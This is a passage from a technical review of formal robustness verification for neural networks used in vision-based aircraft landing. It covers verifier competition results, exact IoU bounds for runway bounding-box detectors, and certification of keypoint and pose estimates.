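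The researchers used Venus, a complete verifier that turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here typically a 0 or 1 for each ReLU that records whether it is on. At first, Venus ran out of memory or time before it had written the constraints. The researchers fixed this by using the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small part of the previous layer.

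They then tested 20 correctly classified images, with a time limit of two hours per image. The grey-level column assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Noise budget | Grey levels | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If that assumption is right, the successful proofs have little practical value. An 8-bit camera records pixel values in whole grey levels, so the two smaller sets contain no image it could record other than the original. Venus proved nothing at the only budget large enough to include another recordable image.

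Kouvaros and colleagues also verified a small network that predicts collisions from eight numbers, including the positions and speeds of two vehicles. Each verification query took less than a second, which shows that much of the difficulty comes from using images.

### Verifier scale in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same set of problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, won in July 2026 by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551, though it ran without a graphics card.

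ACAS Xu, an old aviation benchmark, consists of small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Image networks remain harder. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on several of them.

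| Network | Input | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 32 × 32 colour | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 64 × 64 colour | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 colour | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 classifier | 224 × 224 colour | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million values | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

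The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests and removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so these results do not carry over directly to other networks. VGG16 is the largest network here, but its input sets range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. A proof for one pixel is much easier, so the perfect score does not show that verifiers can handle noise across a whole image of that size. The Collins Aerospace network takes as many input values as a 640 × 640 colour image, and all six of its problems had counterexamples. The competition therefore produced no proof close to the 1024 × 1024 resolution of LARD 2.0.

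Certified training makes proofs easier to obtain by including calculated bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, each checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, one network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for noise of 2 grey levels. For noise of 8 grey levels, a similar network had a clean accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

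Verification time also limits what can be proved about these networks. A wider version of the first network had a higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, so the wider one may be just as robust.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one such error, on a benchmark designed with hidden counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. The tool ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Under the rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, so ACT's result could be a real advance or a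 software error. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. A version of Marabou does this, and Elboher and colleagues hope to use it in later work on Airbus networks.

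## Exhaustive proofs about runway bounding boxes

The proofs about the Airbus and Boeing classifiers only had to show that a label stays the same. A runway detector returns a box, and almost any change to the image moves the box slightly, so a proof has to show that the box never moves too far. Researchers have proved this for some runway detectors, but only on images of at most 256 × 256 pixels that contain a single runway.

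### The box specification

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, stated the property in March 2024 and published their method, VerifIoU, at an avionics conference in 2025. For a set $S$ of altered versions of one image, the property is

$$\min_{x' \in S} \mathrm{IoU}\big(b(x'),\, g\big) \ge t$$

where $g$ is the true box, $b(x')$ is the box to which the detector gives the highest confidence, and $t$ is a threshold, usually 0.5.

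The true box $g$ stays fixed, which is reasonable for noise, brightness and contrast because they don't move the runway. Rossetti (2026), in the blog post *VerifIoU*, points out that a certificate for changes that do move it, such as a camera roll, would have to move the true box along with the image. A rotated runway also no longer fits tightly in an upright rectangle, so the reference shape might have to be a polygon.

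A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient for a landing system. A box that covers only the near half of the runway has an IoU of 0.5 but leaves out the two far corners, and the next stage needs all four corners. A system could add a margin around the box before cropping, but the certificate doesn't show how large that margin should be. Cohen and colleagues do not specify which threshold a landing system needs, or from what distance.

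### Why IoU is hard to bound

Verifiers work with linear bounds, and IoU is far from linear. Suppose a true box is 20 pixels wide and the predicted box differs from it only in its width, $w$. The IoU is $w/20$ if the predicted box is too narrow and $20/w$ if it is too wide, so as $w$ grows, the IoU rises in a straight line to 1 and then falls along a curve. When all four edges can move, the IoU is a ratio of two areas that each depend on products of the edge positions.

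VerifIoU therefore handles the IoU separately from the network. An existing verifier first calculates a range for each of the four edges of the predicted box. VerifIoU then finds the lowest IoU of any box whose edges lie within those ranges, and certifies the predicted box if that value is at least $t$. *Detection as Regression* (2020) had already used a worst-case box in this way, with ranges obtained from randomized smoothing.

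For example, suppose the true box runs from 10 to 30 pixels in both directions, so its area is 400 square pixels. The verifier has shown that each predicted edge stays within 2 pixels of the true one. The predicted left and bottom edges therefore lie between 8 and 12, and the predicted right and top edges between 28 and 32.

The naive approach applies interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula:

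- The overlap is at least 16 × 16 = 256.
- The predicted box has an area of at most 24 × 24 = 576.
- The area covered by the two boxes together is at most 400 + 576 − 256 = 720.
- The IoU is therefore at least 256/720 ≈ 0.36.

This is too low to certify the box at a threshold of 0.5. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 400/256 ≈ 1.56, although no IoU can exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues found the exact bounds by studying how the IoU varies with each edge. If the other three edges stay fixed, the IoU rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls as it moves away. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has every edge at one end of its range, so only 16 boxes need to be checked. In the example, the lowest IoU is 256/400 = 0.64, for the 16 × 16 box inside the true one, so the exact bound certifies the prediction.

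The naive bound is too low because it combines the smallest possible overlap with the largest possible box, and no single box has both. Interval arithmetic caused the same kind of error with the two hidden neurons in the classifier example.

### VerifIoU on approaches to Reykjavík

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, with the aircraft 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 0.6 to 2 km) from the runway. They shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels, so the true runway boxes covered 70 to 706 pixels.

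The network is much simpler than a standard detector. It has three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it outputs the four coordinates of a single box, without a confidence score. However, the layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer, and roughly 900,000 ReLU neurons.

The table shows the percentage of boxes certified at an IoU of 0.5 with edge ranges computed by CROWN. The grey levels are based on an assumed pixel range of 0 to 1, and the contrast budgets are interpreted as changes relative to the original image.

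| Change | Budget | Grey levels | Naive IoU bounds | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 1% | | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 2% | | 32.0 | 58.8 |
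| Contrast | 3% | | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The exact bounds add almost no computing time, because calculating the edge ranges takes far longer than either way of bounding the IoU. The quality of the edge ranges matters just as much. Plain interval propagation certified no boxes. A less compute-intensive mixture of intervals and CROWN certified 8.3% of the runway boxes at the smallest noise budget in the table and none at the other budgets.

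The percentages do not quite match the 40 images. The noise and brightness percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 36 (35, 27 and 10 for noise), while the contrast percentages fit a total of 97. The contrast results may therefore come from a different set of images, which would make them hard to compare with the rest.

All three noise budgets are far below one grey level. Cohen and colleagues also used CROWN without splitting the problem into cases, so some boxes may have gone uncertified only because the bounds were too loose. The study does not show how many uncertified boxes an attacker could push below an IoU of 0.5.

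Stability also varied along an approach. At a brightness shift of 0.002, about half a grey level, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one image taken far from the runway. Cohen and colleagues report elsewhere that all their test boxes were certified at this shift, so that image was probably outside the test set.

Small boxes are harder to certify because the same uncertainty in pixels reduces their IoU more. If the boxes were square, the smallest in the test set would be about 8 pixels wide, and an uncertainty of more than 1.2 pixels in every edge would bring its guaranteed IoU below 0.5. For the largest, about 27 pixels wide, the limit would be 3.9 pixels. Cohen and colleagues suggest either a monitor that catches unstable detections or training that makes the detector easier to certify.

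### Boxes built from anchors

Standard detectors such as SSD and YOLO don't output edges directly. They start from many predefined boxes, called anchors, and predict four offsets for each one, which shift its centre and rescale its width and height. In March 2026, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, extended the proofs to detectors of this kind. For SSD, the horizontal centre $c$ and width $w$ of a predicted box are

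$$c = p_c + v_1\, p_w\, o_c, \qquad w = p_w\, e^{v_2\, o_w}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_w$ are the centre and width of the anchor, $o_c$ and $o_w$ are the predicted offsets, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fixed constants. Verifiers usually replace the exponential with straight-line bounds, which makes the result looser.

IoUCert avoids this loss. Each formula always increases with its offset, so the ends of an offset's range give the exact ends of the range for the centre, width or height. IoUCert then finds the lowest IoU over all boxes whose centre, width and height lie in those ranges, without converting them to separate ranges for the edges.

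In the earlier example, suppose the verifier finds that the centre lies between 19 and 21 and the width between 18 and 22, with the same ranges vertically. Converting these to edges gives a left edge between 8 and 12 and a right edge between 28 and 32, as before. Those edge ranges allow a box from 12 to 28, only 16 pixels wide, although the detector never predicts a width below 18. If the verifier uses the centre and size ranges directly, the worst box is 18 × 18 and the guaranteed IoU rises from 0.64 to 324/400 = 0.81.

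The search for the worst box is now slightly more complicated, because the left and right edges no longer vary independently. For each direction, there are 13 candidate pairs of edges:

- four at the corners of the allowed region;
- eight where its borders cross the positions of the true edges; and
- one at the true edges themselves.

Combining the two directions gives 13 × 13 = 169 candidates. IoUCert discards those that break a constraint and calculates the IoU of the rest.

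The verifier also has to account for which box the detector would select. IoUCert keeps every box that could have the highest confidence for some image in the set. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be selected, but a third box that never exceeds 0.6 could not. The detector is proved robust if every box that could be selected has the right class, a sufficient score and an IoU above the threshold. If all of these boxes fail, the detector is not robust. Any other result is undecided, and Venus, the verifier used on Boeing's classifier, splits the problem into smaller cases.

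IoUCert needed another change to handle YOLOv3, which uses LeakyReLU, a function that shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Earlier verifiers always used the flatter of LeakyReLU's two slopes for the line that bounds the output from below. IoUCert uses the steeper slope when the input range extends at least as far above zero as below it. For example, if the input lies between −1 and 3 and LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by 0.1, a line with slope 0.1 is up to 2.7 below the true output, but a line with slope 1 is at most 0.9 below it.

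### Results for SSD and YOLOv3

Brückner and colleagues trained an SSD with 11.3 million parameters on LARD images at 128 × 128 pixels. They also trained two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a reduced YOLOv3 with 8.7 million parameters, at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128. For each detector, they randomly selected 50 of the test images it handled correctly. The table gives the number of proofs and the average time per image for the two detectors at 128 × 128.

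| Change | Budget | SSD proofs | SSD time | YOLOv3-tiny proofs | YOLOv3-tiny time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) | 48 | 29 s | 50 | 10 s |
| Brightness | 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) | 40 | 731 s | 50 | 191 s |
| Brightness | 0.3 (76.5 grey levels) | 9 | 458 s | 42 | 381 s |
| Brightness | 0.5 (127.5 grey levels) | 0 | 222 s | 40 | 593 s |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 42 | 359 s | 50 | 168 s |
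| Contrast | 0.3 | 30 | 886 s | 43 | 350 s |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 14 | 743 s | 40 | 429 s |

Only three of these 700 queries timed out, all for the SSD at the largest brightness budget. In every other case without a proof, the verifier showed that the detector fails somewhere in the set. These results are therefore much more conclusive than those of VerifIoU. In one counterexample, the IoU of a YOLOv3 box fell from 0.89 to 0.11. The average time drops at the largest SSD budgets, probably because counterexamples are easier to find when the detector is very fragile.

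Brückner and colleagues also tested horizontal motion blur with a kernel 5 pixels wide. At the strongest setting, they proved that 49 of the 50 boxes from the larger YOLOv3-tiny stay acceptable. The proofs took about 433 seconds per image. For vertical blur, they proved this for 44 of the 50.

As with the Airbus classifier, the proofs for very large brightness changes probably allow pixel values outside the camera's range. The larger YOLOv3-tiny still had 12 proofs at a brightness budget of 1.0, although a change that large would turn a real camera image completely white or black. The detector is unlikely to place the box correctly in a blank image, since it failed on all 50 images at a contrast budget of 1.0, which can presumably remove all contrast.

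### Average pooling and tighter bounds

Brückner and colleagues made the proofs much faster with a small change to the detectors, replacing max-pooling with average-pooling. SSD and YOLOv3 normally shrink their feature maps with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Max-pooling is not linear, so a verifier has to approximate it, but a linear bound can represent an average exactly.

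To measure the effect, they trained YOLOv3-tiny at 64 × 64 with each kind of pooling. The two versions were about equally accurate, with mAP@50 of 0.866 for average pooling and 0.869 for max-pooling. For a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier verified all 50 images for the average-pooling version, taking 56 seconds each. For the max-pooling version, it verified 15 and timed out on 33 after half an hour each. Designers who plan to verify a detector can therefore make verification much easier by choosing suitable layers early.

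The improved IoU bounds mattered less. They were over 50% tighter than those of VerifIoU, which Brückner and colleagues rebuilt inside their own system for comparison, but for the SSD at a brightness budget of 0.1, they reduced the average time only from 739 to 731 seconds. Across all the comparisons, they saved at most about 5%, and some runs took slightly longer. Splitting a problem narrows the ranges, which also tightens the simpler bounds, and those are quicker to calculate. The improved bounds should matter more for a verifier that does not split.

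### Training a detector to be certified

The detectors above were trained first and verified afterwards. Certified training instead includes the calculated bounds in the training loss. In the two-pixel classifier example, the margin was $4h_1 - 4h_2 + 1$, and intervals gave a lower bound of −3, although the true minimum was 1. If training reduced the weight on $h_2$ from 4 to ½, the interval bound would become 0 − ½ + 1 = ½, which is enough for a proof. Training this way restricts the network's weights, which usually reduces clean accuracy.

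*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that interval bounds, the loosest kind, have given the best results in certified training. Besides being tight, a bound used in training has to be easy to improve by adjusting the weights, and intervals are simple to calculate. However, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019) reports that using them without adjustments makes training unstable. That paper addressed this with a curriculum that starts with an easier problem and gradually moves to the full one.

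Nirala and Sarkar applied this approach to runways in a 2025 conference paper. According to Lébé and colleagues, the pair modified the YOLOv2 detector, trained it with interval bounds on 128 × 128 crops of LARD images, and then used interval bounds to certify it against ℓ∞ noise. Intervals certified no boxes for the ordinarily trained network in VerifIoU, so their usefulness depends heavily on training. One pass of interval bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Lébé and colleagues nevertheless consider this work, like VerifIoU, too limited in scope for large detectors and datasets.

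Nirala and Sarkar's detector is the only one of these runway detectors trained for certification. VerifIoU could support similar training, which Cohen and colleagues propose as future work, because its exact IoU bounds are quick enough to calculate at every training step. A detector trained this way would learn to keep the worst-case box close to the runway, whereas with bounds on the separate outputs, a one-pixel error counts the same for a near runway as for a distant one.

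### Why the budgets differ so much

VerifIoU certified only 27.8% of boxes with noise of a fifth of a grey level, while IoUCert certified 80% of the SSD's boxes with brightness changes of 25 grey levels. As with the Airbus classifier, much of this gap comes from the kind of change, since noise can alter each of the nearly 200,000 values in a 256 × 256 colour image independently. VerifIoU found the same effect within a single network, certifying fewer boxes at a noise budget of 0.0008 than at a brightness budget ten times as large. Brightness, contrast and motion blur have very few adjustable numbers, so IoUCert's results are almost no evidence of resistance to noise that changes each pixel independently.

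VerifIoU also did far worse than IoUCert for brightness alone, certifying two thirds of its boxes for changes of 2 grey levels. VerifIoU relied on a single calculation of bounds, while IoUCert could split undecided cases and used average pooling to tighten the bounds further. The detectors may also differ in robustness because their designs and training differ. No study has run both methods on the same network and images without splitting, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

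Resolution affects the number of proofs even within one study. At a brightness budget of 0.3, Brückner and colleagues proved robustness for all 50 images with YOLOv3-tiny at 64 × 64, but for only 42 at 128 × 128. The 128 × 128 detector was much more accurate, with an mAP@50 of 0.988 compared with 0.866, so judging by proof counts alone would favour the detector that misses more runways.

A network's training also affects how easily it can be verified. Brückner and colleagues also tested a small YOLOv2 from the annual verification competition on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. They completed proofs for 47 of 50 images at a brightness budget of 0.1, in 24 seconds each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes this network as adversarially trained, with an input of only 52 × 52 pixels. The competition's own property is easier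 to satisfy because it requires only that at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy it even if its most confident box were in the wrong place.

Brückner and colleagues started from images that the detector already handled correctly, so their 80% for the SSD is not a certified accuracy over all test images. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 50 images. A result of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

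### Several runways and full-size images

All of these proofs assume one runway per image. LARD 2.0 includes airports with several runways, where a detector has to return a box for each runway and the verifier has to match each box to the right one. Parallel runways would be especially difficult, because a small change could move the most confident box from one runway to the other.

Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes, is also harder to avoid when there are several objects. For a single object, IoUCert can instead keep only the most confident box. With several runways, the verifier would have to consider every order in which the detector might keep and delete boxes. Brückner and colleagues leave this for future work. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the suppression step, but its guarantee is probabilistic, not an exhaustive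 proof.

Resolution is the most serious limit for distant runways. A 1024 × 1024 image from LARD 2.0 has 64 times as many pixels as the largest images IoUCert handled. Shrinking the whole image wouldn't work, because a runway 7 pixels wide would be less than 1 pixel wide at 128 × 128. Brückner and colleagues had to crop the YOLOv3 images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels. In flight, choosing the crop would require first finding the runway's approximate position, which is the detector's task, and a proof about the crop doesn't cover that earlier search.

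Brückner and colleagues say that attention layers and anchor-free designs remain very hard for current verifiers. That rules out YOLOv8, the anchor-free detector in the LARD 2.0 tests. The proofs also start from images that contain a runway, so they don't show that the detector reports nothing when no runway is in view. Proving that it won't mistake a road or river for a runway would need a different specification, in which no box anywhere in the image can exceed the confidence cut-off.

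## Exhaustive proofs about runway keypoints and aircraft position

A certified runway box only gives the next stage a region of the image to process. The aircraft steers by a position that PnP calculates from the runway corners, so a useful proof has to bound the position error in metres. No published study appears to have proved such a bound for a trained corner network on approach. The closest studies certify either the corner network alone or the keypoints of a parked aircraft seen from above.

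### From metres to pixels

Aviation already has a way of handling position errors. Bruvik and colleagues describe an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for a given operation. The actual error is unknown in flight, so the navigation system calculates a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds only with a specified small probability, even if one measurement has an undetected fault. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

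A robustness certificate would replace that small probability with certainty, but only for a stated set of images.

To see how pixels become metres, take the LARD 2.0 sample camera, with a 60° field of view across 1,024 pixels. Its focal length $f$ is 512/tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels. A runway of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers $w$ pixels, and a small error $\Delta w$ changes the estimated distance by $\Delta Z$:

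$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}, \qquad |\Delta Z| \approx \frac{Z^2}{fW}\,|\Delta w|$$

At 2 km, a runway 45 m wide covers 20 pixels. If the network places one near corner a pixel too far inwards, the runway looks 19 pixels wide and seems to be about 2,106 m away.

| Distance | Runway width in the image | Distance error if the width is one pixel too small | Sideways error if both corners shift by one pixel |
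|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 79.8 pixels | 6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 km | 39.9 pixels | 26 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 km | 20.0 pixels | 106 m | 2.3 m |
| 6 km | 6.7 pixels | 1,062 m | 6.8 m |

This calculation uses only the two near corners and assumes that other instruments supply the aircraft's attitude. A PnP solver also uses the far corners, so its errors would differ somewhat.

Engineers can run the same calculation backwards. Suppose the system at 2 km tolerates an error of 50 m in distance and 10 m sideways. If $e_L$ and $e_R$ are the horizontal pixel errors of the left and right near corners, the limits become

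$$|e_R - e_L| \le 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\frac{e_L + e_R}{2}\right| \le 4.4$$

Most verifiers check one output at a time, so they need a separate allowance for each corner. The largest equal allowance that always satisfies both limits is a quarter of a pixel. This allowance rules out shifting both corners 2 pixels to the right, although that would move the estimated position only 4.5 m. The separate allowances cover about 3% of the error combinations that the aircraft could tolerate.

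### Proofs about the corner stage

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) analysed segmentation networks that run on an autonomous aircraft to estimate its pose during landing. According to Cohen and colleagues, these are U-Nets, which shrink an image to a coarse summary and expand it back to full resolution. The proofs covered noise, brightness and contrast.

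Cohen and colleagues combined these results with their own proofs about runway boxes to estimate how much perturbation the two stages could tolerate when chained together. The table gives the perturbation budget at which each stage reaches a given share of certified images. The last column assumes pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Share certified | Box stage | Corner stage | Both stages | Both, in grey levels |
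|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000003 |
| Noise | 0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.013 |
| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 | |

The corner stage is proven for every image only at a noise budget of 10⁻⁸. This is 20,000 times smaller than the box stage's budget, so it limits the whole chain. A change this small has no physical meaning. For any pixel brighter than about 64 grey levels, adding 10⁻⁸ doesn't change the 32-bit number most software would use to store it. However, the table has no entries between the noise budget at which 100% of images are proven and the one at which 0% are, so many images may tolerate far more noise than the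 worst one does.

Cohen and colleagues call the combination naive, and it is probably too optimistic. Taking the smaller of the two budgets works when both stages certify every image. If each stage certifies 90% of images but they fail on different ones, the full chain is certified for only 80%. The two sets of results also come from different networks.

Another, more basic gap is that any change to the image can move the predicted box, which shifts the crop the corner network receives. To certify the chain, a verifier would have to consider every crop the first stage could produce.

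### Pose limits as classification queries

The proofs about U-Nets cover the keypoints but not PnP. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from a limit on the pose error and works back to the network. The task, developed with Boeing, is to locate a parked airliner in an overhead image using 23 keypoints on the aircraft's surface. The allowed error is 10° in each angle, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third, which is presumably the distance from the camera.

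The method has five steps:

1. Choose an original image and a few altered versions of it. The input set contains these images and every possible blend of them.
2. Approximate PnP near the correct pose by a linear formula that turns the 46 keypoint coordinate errors into six pose errors. The pose limits then become linear limits on the keypoint errors.
3. Find the largest separate allowances that satisfy those limits. With the limits written as $P\,\delta v \le b$, the allowances $\delta v$ must satisfy $\kappa\,|P|\,\delta v \le b$. Setting $\kappa$ above 1 leaves a margin for errors in the linear formula.
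4. Divide the network's heatmap for each keypoint, whose highest value marks the predicted location, into cells as wide as the allowance permits. One cell is centred on the true keypoint. With an allowance of 1 pixel in each direction, the cells are 3 × 3, so a 12 × 12 heatmap becomes 16 cells.
5. Prove that the central cell always has the highest average value.

The last step is an ordinary classification query, with cells in place of labels, so existing verifiers can handle it.

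The result is not quite a proof about the pose. Step 5 guarantees the keypoint's location only if the heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak. Luo and colleagues checked this condition statistically on several thousand images and found it roughly true. They also tested the linear formula by moving every keypoint to the edge of its allowance in millions of random combinations. The pose stayed within the limits in 99.9% of cases with $\kappa = 1$ and in all cases with $\kappa = 2$.

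The altered images included brightness shifts, contrast changes, and people or vehicles pasted beside or on top of the aircraft. Blending represents a range of brightness shifts well. It is less realistic for objects, since blending two pictures of a truck in different places gives two faint trucks instead of one truck in between. Blends also don't represent camera movement.

The table shows results at $\kappa = 1$ for a small network that has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 colour images. The percentages include only images for which the pose was acceptable before any change.

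| Change | Certified, standard pose limits | Certified, limits 1.5 times as wide | Time, standard limits | Time, wider limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±2 grey levels | 56.0% | 88.5% | 223 s | 65 s |
| Contrast, ±1% | 56.0% | 87.4% | 176 s | 49 s |
| Blends of four images with an object beside the aircraft | 55.3% | 85.5% | 73 s | 23 s |
| Blends of four images with an object on the aircraft | 28.0% | 50.4% | 109 s | 60 s |

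Adding a margin to the linear formula ($\kappa = 1.5$) reduced the share certified for brightness from 56.0% to 14.8% under the standard limits.

Luo and colleagues also certified a ResNet-18-based network that has about 12 million parameters and takes 256 × 256 images. They describe it as roughly ten times as large as networks in earlier work of this kind. With the wider limits, they certified 94.0% of images against blends in which 3 × 3 blocks of random pixels covered keypoints. These blocks alter very little of the image. Certification took 26 minutes per image on average.

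Most of the small network's failures probably occur because the separate allowances are too tight for its ordinary errors, and have little to do with the altered images. Even for a contrast change of 0.05%, which changes a pixel's value by at most an eighth of a grey level, 43% of images had no certificate. When Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the standard limits, only about 3 in 100,000 produced keypoint errors that fell within the allowances.

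### Joint limits on the keypoints

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removed the separate allowances and verified all 23 keypoints together. In the runway example, both corners could then shift sideways by up to 4.4 pixels, as long as the width between them stayed nearly the same.

Their method first calculates an outer bound on the heatmaps that the network could produce for the input set. A mixed-integer linear program then searches within that bound for heatmaps whose peaks break the joint limit. If there are none, the keypoints are safe. If there are some, the result is undecided, because the bound also includes heatmaps that no image in the set would produce. The method works directly with the highest value in each heatmap, so the peaks don't have to be symmetrical.

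Luo and Liu compared the two methods on the small network. They also tested 100 random blends for each image and counted the image as passing if all 100 met the limit. The share of images that pass is an upper bound on the share any method could certify.

| Change | Pose limits, relative to standard | Passed random tests | Certified, joint | Certified, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±2 grey levels | 1 | 100% | 99.0% | 54.5% |
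| | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | 0.2 | 100% | 63.7% | 0% |
| | 0.1 | 88.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Four images, object on the aircraft | 1 | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| | 0.5 | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |
| | 0.1 | 67.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

For brightness, coupling the keypoints removes almost all the unexplained failures at the standard limits. It also makes limits of 5°, 2 m and 10 m provable, whereas the separate method certifies nothing at those limits. Even the joint method certifies very few images at a tenth of the standard limits, although most pass the random tests. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to looseness in the bound on the heatmaps.

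The main drawback is a larger search problem. The program needs a yes-or-no variable for every possible peak location, or 64 × 64 × 23 = 94,208 variables. Luo and Liu remove pixels that can never be the highest, which leaves about 50 variables when the objects are beside the aircraft but typically around 1,000 or more when they cover part of it. With four images and the standard limits, the joint method took 36 seconds per image for objects beside the aircraft, compared with 22 for the separate method. For objects on the aircraft, it took 231 seconds, compared with 66. Luo and Liu tested only the small network. A 256 × 256 heatmap would start with 16 times as many variables.

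The joint limits still come from the linear approximation of PnP. They allow much larger keypoint errors than the separate allowances did, so the earlier 99.9% result doesn't apply to them. A full proof about position would also have to bound the approximation's error across the whole joint region.

Coupling should also help with runway corners, because the tolerable errors in the two-corner example form a long, thin region that separate allowances fit badly. But a runway has four keypoints instead of 23, so there are fewer measurements to average out an error. Nobody appears to have tried the joint method on approach images.

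### Choosing what to prove

| Output tolerance | Guarantee for the aircraft | Difficulty of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit for each keypoint | Corners stay close to their true places; the effect on position needs a separate calculation | Lowest, because standard verifiers can handle it |
| Joint region for all keypoints | Position stays within limits if the linear approximation is accurate enough | Higher, and so far shown only on 64 × 64 images |
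| Position error in metres | An error bound that engineers can compare directly with an alert limit | Higher still, because the proof must bound PnP itself |
| Deviation from the glide path | The aircraft stays on a safe descent | Highest, because the proof must include the controller and the aircraft's motion over many images |

Theau and Ducoffe's search over camera roll uses position error as its tolerance, but it is not a proof. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) do prove a result about position by avoiding the neural network. Their method uses a black-and-white image and the known shape of a target, such as runway markings, to calculate a set of poses that must contain the true one. The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of wrong pixels and a camera that reliably captures the target's edges.

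A single limit in metres on position error can also be a poor measure of danger. An aircraft on a 3° glide path is about 105 m high at 2 km. If the runway looks slightly too narrow, the solver may place the aircraft 5% too far back along the line of sight. This is an error of 100 m in distance and about 5 m in height, but the aircraft still appears to be on a 3° path. A height estimate 20 m too high, with the distance correct, would make the path appear to be almost 3.6°. Position limits should therefore be much tighter for height than for distance.

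Proving that the aircraft stays on the glide path would address the danger most directly, but Luo and Liu note that studies of complete control loops usually simplify the camera network or replace it with a model of how images form.

Checks during flight avoid some of these difficulties. Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate the uncertainty of each keypoint and added a consistency test that rejects faulty outputs. The test applies to any image from the camera, not just those close to a verified image, but it can miss errors that look like a real change of pose. Bruvik and colleagues point out that the protection level would be infinite if such errors had no limits on size or kind, so their method considers only a specified list of faults. A keypoint certificate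 could help by proving how far the corners can move, which would limit the size of undetected errors for images in the certified set.

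## Guarantees obtained by sampling

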